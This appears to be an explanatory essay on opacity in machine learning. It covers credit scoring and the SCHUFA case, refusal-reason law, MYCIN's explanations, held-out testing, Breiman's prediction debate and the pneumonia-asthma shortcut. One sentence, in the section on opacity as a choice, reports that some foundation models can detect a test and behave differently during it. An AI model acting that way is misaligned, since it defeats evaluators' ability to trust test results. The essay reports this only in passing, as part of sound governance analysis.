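# The opacity problem in machine learning: how systems were deployed without evidence, and the attempts to supply it

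## What it means for a machine-learning system to be opaque

Machine learning is the practice of fitting a computer model to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Lenders, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use such models to make decisions or advise on them, often in high-stakes settings, where an error can deprive someone of liberty, health, income or a legal right. A system is opaque when the people who rely on it, or whom it affects, cannot know how it works, where it came from or what its limits are. The usual image for this is the black box, a system that outsiders know only by its inputs and outputs because its inside is secret or too complex to follow. Kevin Hamilton, in The Hedgehog Review, traces the image to the years after the Second World War, when engineers and psychologists began to describe both computers and human minds as sets of functions working on incoming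 signals. The image is useful but coarse, because it does not distinguish between the different reasons people may be unable to understand a system.

### A refused loan

Before October 2018, a lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay by grouping them with others who share their characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her a broad outline of its method and her score, which was 85.96 according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023). It withheld the factors behind the score and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her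 complaint in 2020 on the ground that nobody had established a breach of the German scoring rules. The case went on to the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Its judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), includes the referring German court's point that the lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not have the information.

OQ needed to know which facts about her counted, whether they were correct, and what she could change. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), a person in her position typically asks whether the treatment is fair and what to do differently next time. The lender needed to know what outcome the score predicts, how often it is wrong, for which applicants it is least reliable, and whether it still works when economic conditions change.

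A regulator has to judge the whole system. German law permits scoring only with data that are "demonstrably relevant" to the prediction under a recognised statistical method, and it forbids scores based on addresses alone. To check compliance, the commissioner would need the list of inputs, their weights and the statistics that link them to repayment. To investigate suspected discrimination, the commissioner would need refusal and error rates for each group.

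### Fitting a model to examples

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past borrowers. Each record holds some inputs (income, years in the job, missed payments) and a known outcome, repayment or default. These records are the training data, the examples from which developers fit the model's parameters. The developers first choose a form for the model. A simple one is a weighted sum: multiply each input by a weight, add up the results, and convert the total into a probability of default. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are bad. A formula known as the loss measures how bad. For this kind of model the standard choice is

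$$L(w) = \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + w_0)}\right)$$

where $x_i$ stands for the inputs of borrower $i$, $w$ for the weights, $w_0$ for a constant, and $y_i$ is +1 for a default and −1 for a repayment. If a borrower defaulted and the model had put the chance of that at 10%, the borrower adds 2.30 to the loss. Had the model put it at 60%, the borrower would add only 0.51. The computer shifts the weights a little in whatever direction lowers the total, and repeats this until the total stops falling. No one ever writes down a rule that two missed payments outweigh a good salary. If the finished model behaves that way, it is because past borrowers did.

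A model that fits its training examples too closely will do badly on new ones. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, describes a common precaution, which is to fit the model on 80% of the records and track its error on the other 20%. Measuring accuracy on examples set aside in this way is called a held-out test. Because these examples come from the same collection as the training examples, any flaw that runs through the whole collection also affects the test.

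People decide who goes into the records, how to label them, and what the model should predict. De Laat notes that the labels may carry the prejudices of whoever assigned them. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) points out that a lender who wants profit and a lender who wants few defaults will choose different targets, and so get different models. The fitting procedure will then use any pattern that lowers the loss. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) describes a hypothetical credit model that picks up the link between good clothes and income. Good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and the link would fail as soon as applicants dressed well to get loans. Researchers call a pattern like this, which predicts the answer in the collected data but not in the intended use, a shortcut.

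### A card and a printout

Some fitted models fit on an index card. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, present a method for producing such cards from data, and one of their examples estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant in patients who have had a biopsy:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | +4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply bounded) margin | −5 |
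| Spiculated (spiky) margin | +2 |
| Age 60 or over | +3 |

A second table converts the total score into a risk. A patient of 50 with an oval, sharply bounded lesion scores −7, which corresponds to a 6.0% risk. A patient of 65 with the same lesion scores −4, or 13.8%. Anyone can redo the sum, spot a wrongly entered age and see what difference it made. Such a model is called interpretable because its form is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output.

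A neural network also computes weighted sums, but it does so in layers. The first layer computes many different weighted sums of the inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on up to the output. A modest network with 1,000 inputs, two layers of 1,000 units and a single output has just over two million weights. At 500 to a page, the printout would run to about 4,000 pages. It would be complete, but a reader still couldn't use it to find out why the network refused a given applicant. Income has no single weight in the printout. It enters a thousand sums, each of which combines it with all the other inputs, so a higher salary may help one applicant and hurt another.

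Selbst and Barocas trace the difficulty to a few mathematical properties. People can follow a relationship that is linear, always runs in the same direction, has no sudden jumps and involves few variables. They borrow the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's test of whether a person can run the model in their head. A person can do this with the card but is nowhere near able to do it with the network. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still classes every system built on neural networks as opaque both in practice and in principle, and the reviews in *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026) describe the available explanation tools as immature.

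Even a patient who reads every line of her breast-lesion card will not find out why her hospital uses that card rather than another. From the same data, Liu and colleagues produced a second card, which leaves out the oval shape and gives a point for being 45 or over. The two cards are almost equally accurate on held-out cases, but for the 65-year-old above, the first gives a risk of 13.8% and the second gives 21.9%. Liu and colleagues regard this variety as an advantage, perhaps rightly, because doctors can pick the card that best fits what they know.

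### Burrell's three forms, and a fourth

*How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguishes opacity that comes from deliberate secrecy, from a lack of technical skill among the people affected, and from the scale and mathematics of machine learning itself. Much of the later literature starts from these three categories.

SCHUFA's refusal is simply secrecy, which disclosure would fix, but it is hard to decide who should see the information. De Laat starts from the position that everything should be open to everyone, but ends up recommending full disclosure only to oversight bodies, because published training data could expose the people in them, published rules encourage applicants to game them, and firms may lose a competitive advantage.

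Even if SCHUFA had given OQ its source code, she would have needed someone to read it for her. This is the second form of opacity, and overcoming it requires the person affected or the regulator to have expertise. Selbst and Barocas observe that neither problem is unique to machine learning. Long before machine learning, firms kept their criteria secret and laypeople struggled to understand specialists' work.

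Disclosure and expertise are not enough to overcome the third form of opacity, as with the 4,000 pages. One response is to use an interpretable model instead. Another is to seek an explanation, which is an account of why a system gave a particular output, in terms its recipient can use. An explanation produced afterwards by a separate method is called post-hoc, and whether it is faithful to the model must be established separately. A third response is to test the system's behaviour without trying to understand its mechanism.

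Burrell's list leaves out missing documentation. Often nobody recorded where the data came from, what the developers tried and rejected, or the model's failure modes, meaning the kinds of case in which it goes wrong. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) lists inadequate documentation and institutional secrecy among the avoidable causes of opacity. The two need different treatment, because a court can order a firm to hand over a document only if the document exists. Later testing may uncover some failure modes, but it will seldom recover the reasons for a choice that someone made years earlier. The remedy is for developers to record how they made and tested a dataset or model and what they meant it for, preferably as they work.

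Selbst and Barocas use an imagined lawsuit to show how such a record can matter. A lender uses social media data to predict default, the model turns down black applicants more often, and the applicants sue. The engineer can justify using the data only by testifying that they predict default. That testimony gives no intuitive link between the data and default, so the lender would lose under a rule that requires one. But if the team's records show that it tested the model with and without the data and found a smaller racial gap with them, the court has evidence to consider. Inspecting the finished model would not have revealed this, however readable the model was.

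### The reply that opacity is a choice

Several writers think that calling systems black boxes excuses institutions too easily. Kroll argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody judged it fit for its purpose before putting it to use. Others can examine that person's reasons, and if there were none, Kroll considers the deployment malpractice. Kroll adds that aircraft systems are also complex, yet their makers give robust guarantees of safety.

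*The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), by the law professor Ignacio Cofone, describes how a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used a tool named nH Predict to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists at STAT found that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, and a Senate inquiry found that the insurer's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. The few who appeal are unlikely to be typical, so the reversal rate cannot serve as an error rate for all refusals. It was still reason enough to investigate, and the company could have published it without revealing any code. A federal court did not order UnitedHealth to produce internal documents until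 March 2026.

This reply seems right about secrecy and missing records, but it has less force against the third form. A bank may deserve blame for choosing a neural network when it could have chosen a scorecard, but that does not give the refused applicant a reason. Selbst and Barocas also hold that a complex world may sometimes require complex models, which would partly justify the choice. Openness also achieves little for some systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares COMPAS, a sentencing tool whose secrecy a disclosure order could cure, with the most capable foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. Some of these can detect a test and behave differently during it, and full access to their weights and training logs does not solve that problem. Rost was the only rater, covered only six governance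 arrangements, and offers the overall pattern as a hypothesis.

### Trust that rests on evidence

People trust many things without understanding how they work, and they are often right to. Trust in a system is evidence-based when there is a stated claim about the system, evidence for that claim, and someone able to check it.

A claim about a system has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. "Our score is highly predictive" is too vague to test, but "Among applicants for consumer loans in Germany, the predicted default rate is within two points of the actual rate in every age group" can be tested. The evidence then has to bear on that exact claim. A held-out test supports a claim only about cases like those in the collection. For a new hospital or a new country, the developer needs external validation, a test on data from a place, time or population that played no part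 in development. An audit examines a system against stated criteria and can be done by its maker (internal) or by others (external). An assurance case combines claims and evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

None of this requires anyone to follow the arithmetic inside the model. Kroll sees that as an advantage, because in his view a system is trustworthy when it has been validated and outsiders can verify the validation. Selbst and Barocas would add that a score can predict well and still be unlawful or unfair. Evidence about whether it is lawful and fair has to come partly from the record of how people built it.

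The third element, someone able to check, was missing in OQ's case because neither she nor her lender had access. The commissioner's stated ground was that nobody had established a breach, which is not a finding that the score worked. American bank regulators call this missing element "effective challenge". Under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other agencies, the people who provide it must have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to do so objectively, and the standing to get it changed. The agencies accept that outside vendors may withhold code, data and methodology, but still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance. Banks will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring the guidance, which does not cover generative AI.

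## Reasons for credit refusals and programs that explained themselves, 1970 to 1990

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 required an American lender that refused someone because of a credit report to disclose that it had used one, but not to say what in the report had counted against the applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 at first prohibited discrimination based only on sex and marital status. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal credit opportunity (Regulation B)*, Congress added the other prohibited grounds in 1976, including race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The 1976 amendments also required lenders to give refused applicants a written statement of specific reasons or tell them how to get one. In 1983 a federal appeals court called this requirement perhaps the most significant of the changes.

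The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for these rules, described the duty's original purposes in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Judges expected lenders to be less inclined to discriminate if they knew they would have to explain a refusal. The Senate committee behind the amendments also wanted to educate borrowers. Someone who knows why they were refused can try to improve their credit standing or, if the lender relied on wrong information, have it corrected. OQ wanted much the same from SCHUFA four decades later, though the European rights to an explanation grew out of data protection law.

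Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for a refusal. Lenders cannot simply cite "internal standards or policies" or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. A low score may well be the true cause of the refusal, but an applicant who is told only that does not know what to check or change.

The official interpretation of the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal. If a computer scored the application and refused it, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. If the application passed the scoring stage but a loan officer turned it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review. A lender must name a factor that mattered, such as "age of automobile", even when its link to repayment is unclear. But the lender need not explain how or why the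 factor hurt the application, so it may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

### Finding the reasons in a scorecard

Many lenders of the period used scorecards, which work like the breast-lesion card except that more points usually mean a better risk. A refused applicant will have lost points on several factors, so the lender needs a method for deciding which losses were the principal reasons. The usual method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with a baseline, meaning the average points of some reference group on the same factor:

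$$g_j = b_j - s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the applicant's points on factor $j$, $b_j$ is the reference group's average and $g_j$ is the shortfall. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons in the letter.

A hypothetical credit scorecard has two factors and a pass mark of 75. An applicant gets 10 points for job tenure and 15 for debts.

| | Job tenure | Debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 10 | 15 | 25 |
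| Average of all applicants | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Shortfall against those who barely passed | 30 | 23 | 53 |

The main reason for the refusal is debts when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but job tenure when the comparison is with those who barely passed. The scorecard, the applicant and the decision are the same in both cases. The answers differ because the two baselines are only 3 points apart on debts but 20 points apart on job tenure. Most applicants in this pool have manageable debts and short tenure, so this applicant differs from them mainly in debts, but differs from those who barely passed mainly in tenure.

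The official interpretation of Regulation B accepts either baseline, along with any other method whose results are substantially similar to either. Two lenders with identical cards could therefore send the same person different principal reasons and both comply. On a card with a dozen factors, the baseline can determine which ones the letter leaves out, because the interpretation advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. The choice hardly matters on a card with only two factors, since a sensible lender would list both. Shapley values, a much later method for explaining complex models, also depend on a baseline.

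The second baseline looks more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change, because it compares them with people who were approved, but it does not show what change would be enough. If the applicant's tenure points rose from 10 to 40, the total would be 55, still 20 short of the pass mark. The law requires a lender to name the factors that counted most, and the lender can do so correctly without telling the applicant how to get the loan.

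### Credit law and complex models, 2022 to 2026

The subtraction requires each factor to have its own points, as on a scorecard, and a neural network does not assign points to its inputs. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB addressed lenders who used such models and could not say exactly why they had refused someone. It held that the duty to give reasons applies whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defense. A lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons.

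This made the ability to give reasons a condition for using a model. The circular did not ban post-hoc explanations, but the bureau warned in a footnote that they only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The bureau did not say how close the approximation has to be. The scorecard example suggests that this is hard to decide, since even a model with nothing hidden can yield two different principal reasons.

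The circular lasted less than three years as official guidance. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents through a notice titled *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). These included the 2022 circular and a later one on the sample forms that lenders use for refusal letters. The notice, published in the Federal Register (2025), gives general reasons for the withdrawals. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms, it was cutting back enforcement, and it did not think reliance on the old documents justified keeping them. It complained that much past guidance had gone beyond the statutes, but raised no specific objection to the 2022 circular. It also described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

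Withdrawing the guidance did not remove any legal duties, because guidance of this kind does not create them. The Act and Regulation B still require specific reasons. The bureau did change the regulation itself in April 2026, as summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Most importantly, it removed the test for disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended that, and declared that the Act does not recognise such liability. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The changes took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The bureau did not change the duty to give reasons, but the reasons may now be less useful against discrimination.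 Under the bureau's reading, an applicant who learns that she was refused because of a neutral-looking factor that mostly hurts one racial group has a weaker federal claim than before.

States can still act against lenders, as Massachusetts did in July 2025, when its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest (DLA Piper, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*, 2025). Most of the case was about discrimination, but part concerned refusal letters. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees who refused an applicant by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At times the menu lacked educational factors that Earnest's models scored, such as the loan default rate at the applicant's college. When the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest also used a model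 to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, the application went to an employee who did not know why the lending model had refused it. Earnest denies the allegations.

If the accounts are accurate, only the last of these failures had much to do with opaque models. Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard whose factors and weights people had chosen. A menu of reasons with missing entries could produce a false reason even when anyone could read the model.

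Colorado will go further than the federal rules. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), from January 1, 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and offer a way to correct errors. This would let applicants find errors that had too little effect on the decision to appear among the principal reasons for refusal.

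### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

In the same decade that Congress required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and could display its reasoning on request. MYCIN was an expert system, meaning that it applied rules its makers had collected from specialists. Each rule linked a set of conditions to a conclusion and included a number for how strongly the conditions supported it. A value of 0.8 meant strongly suggestive evidence, and 0.1 meant weakly suggestive evidence.

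MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could establish the identity and checked their conditions. If it had not yet determined whether a condition held, doing so became a new goal, which it pursued by applying further rules or asking the doctor. As it worked, it built what Scott, Clancey and colleagues call a history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each point in the tree represented a goal and stored the questions and rules MYCIN had tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if it had failed, why.

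Scott and colleagues print part of a consultation in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. MYCIN first restates the question to show how it has interpreted it. It then finds the current goal in the history tree, moves up one level and prints the goal there, which is to determine the organism's category. It then prints the rule that connects the two goals, Rule 037, and separates the conditions already established from those still open. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. The open condition is that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital. If that is also true, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae,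 a family that includes many gut bacteria. The rule also gives weak support (0.1) to *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

A second WHY moves up another level. MYCIN needs the category to determine the organism's identity, and it displays Rule 003, which compares the organism with the known members of its category.

With HOW, the doctor can instead trace a conclusion back to the evidence for it. Each line of an explanation is numbered, so the doctor can type "HOW 1.3" to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. The reply cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). When the doctor asks the same about the staining result, the reply is "You said so", with a reference to question 11. A doctor who had typed the wrong result could notice the mistake here, much as a refused borrower might find one in a letter of reasons.

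The explanations depended on how the researchers had written the rules. Every rule combined elements from a library of 60, and each element had a template for turning it into English. The element for drawing a conclusion, for example, had slots for the object, the attribute, the value and the strength of the evidence. MYCIN could fill in the templates to print any rule as a sentence, including a new one if its author had used the standard elements. It could also find the ways it might recognise a certain bacterium by searching for rules with that name in the value slot.

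MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice, so there was more reason to think them faithful than if a separate method had generated them. But MYCIN could read its rules and not the code that decided when to apply them. The programmers had built their own knowledge of that code into the explanation routines, and if they changed one without the other, the explanations could be wrong.

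### What physicians wanted

Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's principal designer, also tried to find out whether doctors cared about any of this. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a study first published in 1981, asked 146 physicians what a computer consultant should be able to do. The physicians rated 15 statements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). These are some of the averages:

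| A consultation system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and flexible enough to use anywhere, at any time | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

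Explanation ranked first among the questionnaire's 15 statements. Doctors were not asked to choose between a program that explained itself and one that was more often correct, so the ranking does not show that they cared more about explanations than about accuracy. The statements about error required a program never to make a mistake, and a physician who knew that colleagues make mistakes could reject those statements and still want a program that was nearly always right.

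The sample was not typical of the profession either. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had enrolled in a Stanford course on medical computing, taught by people who were developing such systems. The other 61 were Stanford faculty members or affiliated local doctors, and had replied to a survey sent to 149 (41%). Teach and Shortliffe found differences between groups of physicians in their expectations about computers but not on this scale, which makes it less likely that the enthusiasts alone produced the result. Even so, the physicians were giving opinions about imagined systems, so the survey could not show whether they would read an explanation during a busy clinic, or whether it would help them catch bad advice.

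### Why a trace was not a justification

A trace of MYCIN's reasoning shows which rules it used, but not why anyone should believe them. In the printed consultation, a doctor can see that a negative answer to the hospital question points towards the Enterobacteriaceae with a strength of 0.8, but not why the place of infection matters or why the figure is 0.8 rather than 0.6. Typing WHY again only brings up the next goal.

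When William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, tried to use its rules to teach medical students, he found that a rule could omit the medical reason behind it. In a 1983 article he discussed a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The specialists knew that the drug can permanently discolour developing teeth, but the rule contained only the age and the prohibition. Students could memorise it, but they could not tell from it when an exception might be justified, for instance when the infection was a greater danger than stained teeth.

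William Swartout, who worked on a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. He argued that much of the reasoning behind a program's instructions is lost when a programmer writes them from medical knowledge, and he made an early case for documentation as a remedy for opacity. He gave a second program a description of the relevant medicine and had it write the advisory program, recording every step. The finished system could then refer back to the causes and effects behind an instruction.

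Credit law had the same limit from the start. A lender can give "age of automobile" as its reason for refusing credit without showing that older cars are associated with unpaid loans. An accurate reason could help an applicant or a doctor find a factual error, but not judge whether the rule was sound.

Clancey and Swartout could hope to recover the missing justifications because people had written the rules and could usually explain why. Neural networks, which attracted many researchers again in the late 1980s, had no rules written by people. MYCIN's method of explanation needs separate rules that either apply or fail, and named intermediate conclusions, such as the category of an organism. In a typical network, nearly every weight contributes to every output, so a trace of the modest network in the earlier example would fill most of its 4,000 pages. The network's intermediate results are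 unnamed numbers, so the templates have nothing to translate. Developers also had no specialist to ask about any single weight, because nobody had chosen it. They could still count how often the network's answers were right.

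## How test accuracy became the ground for trust, 1990 to 2012

A developer who has the correct answers can count a model's mistakes without knowing how the model works. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) describes a group of researchers who judged every model by how well it predicted. From the mid-1980s, these young computer scientists, physicists and engineers, along with "a few aging statisticians", took up neural networks and decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. They worked on problems such as speech, handwriting and financial markets. In 1992 the American standards institute NIST set up a contest using 223,000 images of digits handwritten by more than 2,000 people. A method by Yali Amit and Donald Geman, which averaged the results of over 1,000 trees, got 0.7% of 50,000 test images wrong. Breiman put this close to the limit of human error.

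### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose a model makes mistakes at an unknown rate $R$ across a whole population of cases. Its developers try it on $n$ cases that played no part in the fitting, and it gets a fraction $\hat{R}$ of them wrong. If those cases are independent random draws from the population, an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the two rates are far apart:

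$$P\left(|\hat{R} - R| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Let $d$ be the chance of a misleading test that the developers will tolerate. Setting the right-hand side equal to $d$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin of error:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/d)}{2n}}$$

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used a test set of 4,352 pneumonia patients. For $d$ = 0.05, 2/$d$ is 40, and its natural logarithm is 3.689. Dividing that by twice the number of patients, 8,704, gives 0.000424, and the square root is 0.0206. In at least 95% of tests of this size, the measured error rate lies within about 2.1 percentage points of the true one. If a model gets 15% of the test patients wrong, its true error rate is probably between 13% and 17%.

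The formula does not depend on the model's internal workings, so a scorecard with five lines and a network with two million weights get the same margin. The test therefore provides evidence even about models that nobody can interpret.

The guarantee holds only if the developers settle on a model before they see its test results, a rule that is easy to break. If they try 100 models on the same 4,352 patients and report the best, the margin must grow to 3.1 points to cover all 100 models. The margin also applies only to the average error rate across all patients. If 100 of the patients share some condition, the test estimates the error rate for people like them only to within about 14 points. A model that got all 100 wrong would add 2.3 points to the overall rate.

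The most important condition is that future cases come from the same population as the test cases. Breiman described this as the one assumption in the field's theory, that the data are drawn independently from a single unknown distribution. A test set from the same collection as the training data cannot show that the assumption is false.

Two of Breiman's consulting projects show how much depends on how developers set aside test cases. In the mid-1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. Breiman's team had seven years of records with more than 450 weather variables. It fitted its formulas to the first five years and tested them on the last two, and the project failed because the formulas produced too many false alarms. For another project, on detecting chlorine in chemical compounds, the team split 30,000 compounds at random,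 fitted a decision tree to 25,000 and got about 95% of the other 5,000 right. The ozone test was closer to the intended use, because forecasters predict days that come after their data. The chlorine figure holds for compounds like those already in the database, but the test did not show whether later samples would resemble them.

### Breiman's case for prediction

By 2001, testing a model's predictions on held-out data was routine in machine learning but rare in statistics journals. Breiman thought statisticians were making a serious mistake. By his estimate, 98% of them assumed a formula for how nature produces the data, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, then fitted it and drew conclusions from the weights. A much smaller group treated nature's mechanism as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted well.

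Breiman argued that conclusions drawn from a fitted formula describe the formula, and that they apply to the world only if the formula resembles the process that produced the data. Statisticians seldom checked whether it did. He recalled a study that predicted university salaries from gender and measures of academic performance. The weight on gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether the formula fitted the data. The standard tests of fit were also weak. When Breiman simulated data with seven variables and a known amount of curvature, the tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. A more direct check is to compare the model's prediction for a new case with the actual outcome.

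The strongest part of Breiman's article challenges the idea that a readable formula, unlike a network, shows how the world works. Suppose a statistician wants the best formula that uses five out of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 candidates, and usually many of them have errors within 1% of the lowest but differ on which variables are important. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The two breast-lesion cards are an example, since they were equally accurate but gave very different results for the same patient. Someone who gives up accuracy to get a readable model may therefore get an explanation that the data support no better than many others. Networks have the same problem. Breiman once fitted a small one 100 times from random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the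 same test error.

The price of readability could be high. A random forest, Breiman's preferred method, fits many decision trees with some randomness in each and lets them vote. He compared the test errors of forests and single trees on ten datasets, including these:

| Dataset | Single tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten or printed letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
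| Soybean diseases | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He advised getting accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works. He thought an accurate model could give more reliable information about the data than a simple one with a poor fit. The diabetes result suggests that the amount of accuracy lost by choosing a readable model varies a good deal from problem to problem.

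People can also draw unsupported conclusions from readable models. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree of delays in criminal trials, in which one branch separated District N from the rest because trials there took longer. On his way out he heard one judge tell another that he had known the people in District N were dragging their feet, but the tree didn't show who was responsible for the delays.

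### The replies

The journal printed four replies with the article. In *Comment*, David Cox wrote that Breiman had based his attack on mainstream statistics "in part on a caricature", but that the caricature had enough truth in it to be worth considering. *Remembering Leo Breiman* quotes Cox as preferring to start from a question or a scientific hypothesis, whereas Breiman started from data. Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac, discussed which predictors should count as important. Emanuel Parzen also replied.

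Bradley Efron made the objection most relevant to medicine and credit. "Prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient", he wrote, because most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causes. *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2020), a blog run by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's group, quotes this alongside a similar remark by Cox, who distrusted any method of choosing models that ignored the broader purpose of the analysis. Robert Kass, looking back after 20 years in *The Two Cultures*, still thought Breiman had held statistical models to an impossible standard by expecting them to represent well-established mechanisms.

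Each side is right in some cases, depending on how the model is used. A program that reads postcodes only has to read them correctly, and its reading does not change what the sender wrote. When a hospital predicts a patient's risk of death, however, it acts on the prediction and changes the risk, so a model can predict the recorded outcomes very well and still give bad advice.

### The pneumonia study

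This had already happened, or nearly happened, when Breiman wrote. In the mid-1990s a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals were to admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which would save money and spare low-risk patients the dangers of a hospital stay.

The researchers compared models by their AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The error rate would be less useful here. In the dataset that Caruana and colleagues later re-analysed, about 11% of patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be wrong only about 11% of the time, yet it would identify none of the patients who died.

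A neural network reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, the weighted-sum model from the loan example. On another dataset, the network led by about 0.02. Although the network did better on the held-out tests, the researchers judged it too risky for real patients and went ahead with logistic regression.

Their reason came from a third method, which was less accurate than the network but produced rules that people could read. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia, often straight to intensive care, and treated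 them aggressively. Asthmatics probably also paid more attention to their breathing and sought help sooner. This early, aggressive care worked so well that they were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

The rule therefore described the records accurately but was dangerous to use. A hospital that relied on it to decide whom to send home might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive. The held-out test could not reveal this danger, because the asthmatics in the test set had received the same care as those in the training data. A model corrected to rate asthmatics as high-risk would have scored worse on the test, because it would have predicted deaths that did not occur.

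The researchers saw the asthma rule in the output of the rule learner and inferred that the network, fitted to the same data, had picked up the same pattern. People often retell the story as if the researchers had found the error by looking inside the network and rejected the network because of it. Logistic regression had also picked up the pattern, as a negative weight on asthma, which the researchers could simply set to zero or make positive. They knew ways to repair the network too, such as refitting it without the asthmatic patients, but they rejected it because they could not tell what else might need repair. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive treatment, the network might have rated them as low-risk without anyone knowing to check for the error.

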